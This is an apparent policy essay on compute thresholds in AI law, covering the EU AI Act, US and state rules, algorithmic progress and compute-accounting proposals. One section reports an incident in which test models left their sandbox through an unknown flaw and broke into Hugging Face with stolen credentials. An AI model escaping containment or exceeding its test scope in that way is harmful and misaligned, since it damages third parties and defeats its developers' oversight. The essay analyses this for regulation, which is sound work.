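
Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute toward a threshold, because the research linking compute to performance uses pretraining compute, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. The second reason has weakened since 2024, because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning. If half of a model's operations went into post-training, a rule that counted only pretraining would leave out half the total.

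Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, through methods "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

The difference can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10²⁴ FLOP, entirely on text generated by another model of the same size, and keeps one in ten of the generated tokens. As with the synthetic data described earlier, generating the text takes about 20 operations for every six spent on training. If the compute used to generate the discarded text counts, the total rises to 3×10²⁴ × 26 ÷ 6 = 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP. The model would then pass Europe's 10²⁵ threshold, although its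 training run alone uses less than a third of the threshold amount.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report on powerful models that might threaten national security. It left the Secretary of Commerce to set the final definition of which models counted. Until then, according to Epoch AI, it covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and what they found when they tried to make the model misbehave.

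The order's separate rule for clusters applied at a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or 101,000 at 16 bits. With Rubin chips, 5,700 would be enough at 8 bits. The cluster rule missed some owners who could train a model large enough to report. An owner of 40,000 H100s didn't have to report the cluster, but could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 86 days and would then have had to report the model.

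Congress has not replaced the order with a law since President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### What the biological threshold covered

In early 2024, Epoch AI collected nearly 100 models trained on protein, DNA or RNA sequences and plotted the training compute of 46 of them. One of them, xTrimoPGLM-100B, used about six times the threshold. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. It was therefore close to the training compute of the largest biological models of the day, and a regulator would have had only a few models to examine.

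The American reporting rule would probably have been hard to apply to xTrimoPGLM-100B, the clearest case, because its developers were in China. American developers soon exceeded the threshold too. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024, while the order was in force, and its largest version was trained with nearly 11 times the threshold amount of compute. Evo 2, which used 22 times the threshold, came out just after the order ended.

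Some of the most useful biological models were below the threshold. AlphaFold 3 took about half the threshold amount of compute, and AlphaFold 2 took a fortieth. The order might not have covered them at any size, because its wording referred only to sequence data and structure predictors also learn from measured structures. Tencent's small protein model was also far below the threshold, but it matched ESMC, which was above the threshold, at predicting the effects of mutations.

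The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and learned partly from databases of proteins and genes. Most of its training data was ordinary text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. The same exception could have covered a much larger model. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP typically covers around ten trillion tokens, while the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, at 300 amino acids each, would come to about two trillion tokens. A developer could have trained on all of those sequences, used text for the other four-fifths of the data, and had no duty to report until the run reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

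### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

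Llama 3.1 405B is well above this threshold, and GPT-4 probably is too. DeepSeek-V3 is at a third of it, so it could enter the stricter category only if the Commission designated it.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a lower figure of 10²³ FLOP to help decide what counts as a general-purpose model. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than that and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models have lighter duties, mainly to document how they built them and to follow copyright law. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP, or about 420 H100s for 90 days.

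The guidelines exclude models with a narrow task, even if training them took more than 10²³ FLOP. Their examples include models that only transcribe speech, play chess or video games, or forecast the weather. This excludes FourCastNet 3, a weather model trained with about 10²³ FLOP, from a law meant for chatbots. It also seems to exclude Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences rather than language.

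Video models fall on the other side of that boundary because they turn text into video. Meta's Movie Gen would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP if all its chips had run for 90 days. A commercial video model trained with that much compute could therefore face Europe's strictest duties, while the largest DNA model would face none of them. That result is odd if the purpose is to find models that could help someone cause mass harm.

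### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law describes a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and suited to many tasks, so a specialised model would probably not count as a frontier model, even if its training passed the compute threshold.

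Every developer of a frontier model must report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send California summaries of how it has assessed the risks of using its models internally. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

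Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend changes each year, so changing the 10²⁶ threshold requires new legislation.

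New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, also with a 10²⁶ threshold. To be covered by that version, a model also had to have a computing cost of more than $100 million, but the minimum was much lower for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

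Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, says all three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that SB 53 inspired the other two laws and that, in implementing it, California still has to decide which companies to cover, among other things.

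| Rule | Threshold | H100s for 90 days | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, all models | 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,000 | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order, mainly biological sequence data | 10²³ FLOP | 38 | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order, clusters | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 50,000–101,000 H100s, for any length of time | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,800 | In force |
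| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, and produces language, images or video | 38 | In use |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 38,000 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with a test of the developer's size | 38,000 | Enacted |

### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI wanted to measure the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated network, where the only route out was an internal service that fetched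 software from public sites.

The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they got in partly with stolen passwords or keys. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

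SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state, which KQED attributes to the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer must report such an incident within 15 days, but to qualify, it must have killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Nothing on that scale happened at Hugging Face.

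One category in the law does not require an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED takes the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but this is open to dispute because OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had not asked them to leave the test network.

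Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, whose disclosure put most of the company's 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP, has given a different explanation. He says California's own review found that the compute threshold was the obstacle, while KQED's account doesn't mention compute. Both explanations could be true, because either obstacle would have been enough. If the models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they were not frontier models under SB 53 and its incident rules did not apply to them, but even above that threshold the incident still had to meet the definition. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold mattered, though the definition would have been a problem either way.

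A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but that the work isn't finished.

California's government has since proposed a much broader system. Its report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* came out on 18 November 2026, after what the state described as dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and release, and expand incident reporting. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

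If "all AI companies" is meant literally, a compute threshold would no longer determine which companies have to meet the basic standards, though it could still determine which ones face the more expensive standards. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Part of the legal framework already exists, as Newsom recently signed one act on independent organisations that assess AI models and another that creates a state register of AI auditors.

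### How many models cross 10²⁶

A threshold that covers a handful of models when it becomes law may cover hundreds a few years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how fast this would happen. It projects the size of the largest training run each year from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that other training runs will be spread out below the largest in roughly the same pattern as in the past.

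| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 | About 80 | 528 |

The median forecast for the start of 2026 was about ten models. These figures include only notable models and count a base model and its later versions as one. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold.

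No complete count exists to check the forecast against, because so few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 and Grok 4 are above 10²⁶. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly is too, but most of Anthropic's 2026 releases are below it. The conservative forecast of about ten models by the start of 2027 looks closer than the median of 30, unless other companies have trained many more large models than they have revealed.

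Epoch AI's median scenario assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It did not allow for a company reaching the frontier with smaller runs. When a company does this, regulators have fewer models to examine than Epoch AI expected, but some of the most capable models also fall below the compute threshold.

Lower thresholds cover many more models. When Epoch AI made its forecast in May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, and fewer than half of them met its standard for a notable model. Applying the strictest duties at that level would have meant supervising hundreds of models, many of them obscure.

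### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower federal threshold in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and bring in an independent evaluator.

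A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggested that the law might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the proposal would cover only a few developers.

Anthropic's earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested lower thresholds for company size, such as about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The newer proposal covers smaller models than California's law does, but exempts some companies that Anthropic's first suggestion would have covered.

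A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October. David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, responded with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he argued on 30 November that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so rules meant to make AI safer would also protect leading companies from competition.

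Sacks has a good case against using a threshold of 10²⁵ operations as the only test. Many start-ups can raise enough money to rent the chips for a training run of that size. His word "eventually" is fair, because a fixed number of operations gets cheaper every year.

The objection is much weaker against the June proposal, which would cover a start-up only if it also met one of the size tests. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford to write a risk report. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the leaked bill as a translation of the June ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps both size tests, most Silicon Valley companies would remain exempt for a long time.

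The proposal's size tests also create a gap. A company with little revenue and $900 million in yearly research spending would be exempt, though that money could rent enough H100s for 54 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or five of 10²⁶. A smaller company could also build something dangerous and be exempt because of its finances. California's law handles this better in one respect, because any developer that passes 10²⁶ FLOP has at least the basic duties, whatever its revenue.

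Sacks's figure for leading models, 10²⁷ FLOP, would be a poor threshold, since even 10²⁶ leaves out most of the Claude models of 2026. Of the round numbers, 10²⁵ currently best fits the most capable general-purpose models. It would also cover older models such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer is large enough to be covered anyway.

However, a lower threshold wouldn't have made the Hugging Face incident reportable. Anthropic's proposal defines critical incidents much as SB 53 does. It would add the theft of a model's weights even when nobody is hurt, but it still counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and it excludes evaluations designed to produce deceptive behaviour. In the reported account, OpenAI's models stole no weights and injured nobody. To learn about such incidents, a government would need to change the definition as well as the threshold.

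Safety advocates, by contrast, have criticised the draft bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that the draft bill might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. On this view, the duties triggered by crossing the threshold matter more than where it is set.

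### Can one threshold serve every field?

The next table lists models from different fields and shows which of the three thresholds each one passes on compute alone, ignoring exemptions for narrow tasks.

| Model | Produces or predicts | Training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular structure | 4.7×10²² | None |
| FourCastNet 3 | Weather | 1×10²³ | About level with 10²³ |
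| Z-Image | Images | 4×10²³ | 10²³ |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2×10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language | 3.3×10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Language | 3.8×10²⁵ | 10²³ and 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | Language and images | 5×10²⁶ | All three |

No single compute threshold sorts these models by how much scrutiny they deserve. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 45 times too high to cover Evo 2. Covering AlphaFold 3 would require a threshold below 4.7×10²² FLOP, an amount of compute that costs about $78,000 in chip time. That threshold would also cover Stable Diffusion from 2022, OpenAI's Dota 2 player, Nvidia's robot model GR00T N1 and several hundred language models. Regulators would have to review so many harmless models that the threshold would be useless as a filter.

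Separate thresholds for separate fields are better, and the 2023 order was right to set one for biology a thousand times lower. But a lower threshold only corrects for the smaller size of biological models. Thresholds also work only if compute correlates with ability, and that correlation is weaker in biology than in language. The training compute of the biological models described earlier also varies about 6,000-fold, from RoseTTAFold to Evo 2, so even a threshold for biology alone has to leave out most of the field.

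A compute threshold for biological models could still help if it triggered only light requirements. Few developers train protein or DNA models above 10²³ FLOP, and those that do are mostly companies and institutes that a regulator could easily contact. Developers of biological models rarely document a risk assessment before release, so requiring one for the largest models would give governments information they don't have now. Treating every model below the threshold as safe would be a mistake, as would restricting a model merely because it is above.

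The wording would need to change too. A rule could count the operations a developer spends on biological data, whatever else the model learns, instead of applying only when most of the data is biological. In the earlier example of a 10²⁵ FLOP run with one-fifth protein sequences, the count would be 2×10²⁴ FLOP, 20 times the old threshold, and the developer would have to report it. AlphaFold 3 would still fall below the threshold.

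## How better methods change what a given number of chips can do

The case for compute governance depends on the most dangerous AI capabilities needing very many chips. But a capability that needs that many when it first appears could need far fewer a few years later, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. They call this algorithmic progress. It includes better network designs, training data and training settings, but not faster chips, which lower the chip count separately.

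### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, which studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would halve three times in two years, so a capability that took 38,000 H100s 90 days to train would take about 4,800 H100s the same time two years later. Rubin chips are four times as fast as H100s at 16 bits, so about 1,200 of them would be enough.

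Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving even faster, about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that both figures are misleading, though its author says they have no experience training language models. One reason is that some inventions help large models more than small ones. Suppose a design from 2018 saves ten times as much compute at the model sizes of 2025 as it did at first. Someone comparing models across those years would find a further tenfold gain in methods, even if nobody invented anything after 2018. The essay attributes most of Epoch AI's trend to two changes of this kind, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla finding about balancing model size and data.

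Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. When a company adds chips to a cluster, the extra networking might cut utilisation from 60% to 40%. Engineers who get it back to 60% could record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, though each chip does no more than it did before the expansion. The essay's own estimate is that learning algorithms, excluding the transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It treats better data as a separate source of progress.

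Patel and Han (2026) have since measured both in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Training used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes one H100 about eight hours. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, halving it every 13 months.

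A comparison with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, suggests a similar or slower pace. The programmer Andrej Karpathy built nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training nanochat cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, according to the February essay. Chip time fell much less than cost. GPT-2 took 32 TPU v3 chips for a week, equivalent to about 670 H100-hours by peak speed, while nanochat took eight H100s for three hours. That is a 28-fold reduction in seven years, or one halving every 17 months.

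| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | H100s needed after two years, starting from 38,000 | Years until 40 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 2,400 | 5 |
| Epoch AI's older estimate | 2.8-fold | 4,800 | 7 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 10,700 | 11 |
| The February essay, learning algorithms only | 1.3-fold | 22,500 | 26 |

The last column extends each trend well beyond its evidence, and the two slower estimates have further limits. The essay's figure leaves out improvements in data. Patel and Han tested only small models, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large ones, which can learn from poorer material. They also think better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't show. Still, a 12-fold gain from data matters for oversight because these datasets are public, so a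 small developer can download one and benefit without doing the research.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Evidence from 2026 suggests that pretraining progress has sped up, at least at OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed loss as a measure that all developers could share. He acknowledged that this would show competitors where the company stood.

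Loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower (better) when a base model gives more probability to the token that comes next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

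*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models by release date. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, which was taken from its own code and kept out of training. The paper fits two straight lines that meet where the trend changes. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The multiple ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

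Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this doesn't mean that algorithmic progress became seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved to larger runs with the chips it had gained in the meantime. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research, and GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to use more than 100,000 chips for pretraining. If gw is right, part of the drop came from catching up and won't continue at the same pace. Knowing the training compute for each of the 13 models would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, but OpenAI hasn't published those figures.

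The measurements have weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits that it had little text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would improve their results in a test on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* weakens that objection. It measured the loss of openly available models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the choice of text made little difference to the results.

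Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Its figures come from different text, so they aren't directly comparable with the other company's. But Techkoll reports that two broader measures of ability stayed on their earlier trends: METR's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. That would fit Epoch AI's earlier finding that three of four measures of ability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

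OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that its base models improved quickly in 2026, but much weaker evidence that the compute needed to reach a given ability is falling faster than before.

### Why large developers usually get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that falling compute requirements help large developers as well as small ones, through two effects. The access effect lets more groups train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every group get more from the compute it already has.

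Suppose methods improve so much in two years that the same result takes an eighth as many chips. A start-up with 4,800 H100s can now match what a large company did with 38,000 two years ago. But the company can use the same methods, and its 38,000 chips can now do what would once have taken 304,000. It still has about eight times as much compute as the start-up, so it will usually reach new capabilities first.

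Some methods widen the lead of developers with more chips because they save more compute in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A start-up that copied the design for a small model would gain little. Patel and Han suspect that better data helps small models more, in which case it may narrow the lead.

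The performance effect gives regulators warning. If large developers have to test their models and report the results, the government can learn about a dangerous capability years before a small group could train a model that has it. A capability that first took 38,000 H100s would take 400 after about four and a half years at Epoch AI's older rate, or a little over three years at Amodei's. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software, prepare vaccines or tighten checks on dangerous materials. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend such defences, along with closer scrutiny of the largest developers.

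Watching large developers won't stop the capability from spreading, because released or stolen weights can spread it within days. Sometimes it won't give any warning either, because a company may fail to test for the ability that turns out to matter. The case for watching them is also weaker in fields limited by data, such as protein structure, where the group with the most chips may not be the first to make an advance.

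Even for general-purpose models, having the most chips no longer means doing the largest training run. Anthropic was using the equivalent of more than a million H100s, yet most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Much of a model's capability now comes from computation that can be left out when only one training run is counted.

### Compute outside the main training run

Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari describes four ways to get frontier abilities from a model that stays below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model or spend more compute on each answer.

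Distillation also lets one developer benefit from another's compute. Suppose a "teacher" model with 400 billion weights writes 100 billion tokens, and a "student" with 8 billion weights trains on them:

training the student: 6 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 4.8×10²¹ FLOP

writing the text: 2 × 400 billion × 100 billion = 8×10²² FLOP

Training the student model takes about two H100s for 90 days. Having the teacher model write the student's training text takes at least 30 H100s, but the student's developer can buy that text from the company that runs the teacher. Neither figure includes the chips used to train the teacher.

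Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, probably explains much of the fall in the cost of using AI. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running benchmarks on many models. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that the efficiency of running models improves about threefold a year. The February essay attributes most of this improvement to distillation from ever better large models. But distillation requires a capable model to learn from, so it usually spreads a capability that a large developer already has.

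Post-training can make a model much more capable without changing the base model's loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose base models had roughly the same loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models improve by 16.6 points a year on its index, so a 22-point gain would equal about 16 months of progress.

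Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in openly available models comes from outside pretraining, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. For base models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so gains outside pretraining made up about 52% of that improvement, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. This shows that developers can get much more out of a base model without new pretraining, though Ivanov warns that the result might not apply to closed models such as Claude and GPT.

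Inference compute can replace some training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers directly might take only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts or reason at length. That would cut the training requirement from 38,000 H100s to 380, though these figures are illustrative. At Chinchilla's ratio of data to weights, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 91 billion weights. Writing 10 million tokens on one difficult problem would then take 2 × 91 billion × 10 million = 1.8×10¹⁸ FLOP, or about five H100-hours at 10% utilisation, which would cost $10 at $2 an hour.

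A company with a billion users could not afford to spend ten dollars per question. Such companies instead train their models for longer to make each answer cheaper. Patel and Han write that this is why companies train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as under Chinchilla's recommended ratio. Someone who needs only a few answers can train a model for less time and spend more on each answer, which works best when wrong answers are easy to recognise.

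A developer could also try to avoid attention by spreading a run over many sites. The largest companies' linked sites are still easy to find, but smaller groups can train over the ordinary internet. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a language model with 10 billion weights this way, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The run took about 6×10²² FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of Grok 4's. Others have since trained larger models over the internet, but no known run of this kind has come near 10²⁶ FLOP. For now, the method can hide runs about the size of AlphaFold 3's, which a developer could already hide easily in one room.

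### Limits on loss and on total compute

Pachocki proposes limiting what a base model can do rather than how much compute is used to train it. Companies would agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limit would still apply if better methods let a company reach it with a tenth of the chips. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Companies held back in pretraining would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods. If Ivanov's estimate holds for closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Regulators also couldn't check a model's loss by counting chips.

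Another approach is to count all the compute a company uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share that goes into making models more capable. In its example, a company cuts that share from 66% to 20% and uses much of the freed compute to serve customers.

The company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, when, on which type of chip and with what code or data. If an AI agent started the job, the company would record which agent. Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and estimate how much compute sat idle. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the group that doesn't improve capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results.

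Such a count would include the experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that a rule about a single training run can miss. Splitting a large run into smaller ones wouldn't reduce the total. Regulators could compare the total with the number of chips the company owns or rents, which outsiders can estimate fairly well.

Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They especially worry that a company might use chips outside the audited total or label capability research as something else. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. Six percent of the chips Anthropic was using in December 2025 would be about 71,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. An audit that accurate could confirm that a company had cut its research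 by two-thirds, but it couldn't rule out a secret training run.

California's legislature is considering a similar limit in Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its main rules would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, including staff pay. From April 2027, these developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier research. They would also have to wait for a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate that research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank. From July 2027, a state agency could impose further limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum amount of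 compute for safety work.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They think it could, at best, delay dangerous developments by about a year, giving researchers more time to work on safety and governments more time to agree on longer-lasting limits. Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses it in *RTFB*, but would have opposed it a year earlier because of the risk that the law would be badly implemented. Mowshowitz rejects the idea that the bill would protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from competition, because its main restrictions would apply to them and not to smaller rivals.

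A weakness of percentage caps is that the permitted amount grows with the company. Under a 20% cap, Anthropic could have used about 238,000 H100-equivalents for research in December 2025, enough for six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and a fixed percentage would have let its research computing grow just as fast. The rule would also be harder on a company with few customers, which might have to rent out its chips or leave them idle. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, the online name of an OpenAI employee, has reservations about percentage caps but supports other parts of the bill.

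Lifland and colleagues worry most that neither rule covers work with models trained on less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They think methods are improving so fast that a new model below that line could outperform the older, larger ones that the waiting period allows, so companies would lose little by doing their research with small models. At the rates estimated above, this would happen only if the older models were not much larger. Even if methods improve fourfold a year, six months of progress only halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A new model trained on just under 10²⁵ FLOP would match a six-month-old one trained on about 2×10²⁵, but not one trained on 10²⁶. The exemption would become a bigger problem if progress sped up or the waiting period were longer.

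Enforcement would also start slowly. Companies would have to report how they divide their compute, but independent checks of those reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit, and each company could choose how to count its operations. AI research could also move to start-ups. They could use a large developer's newest model without waiting, and their work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues expect that some of the results would get back to the large developer.

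## How to oversee risky models that need few chips

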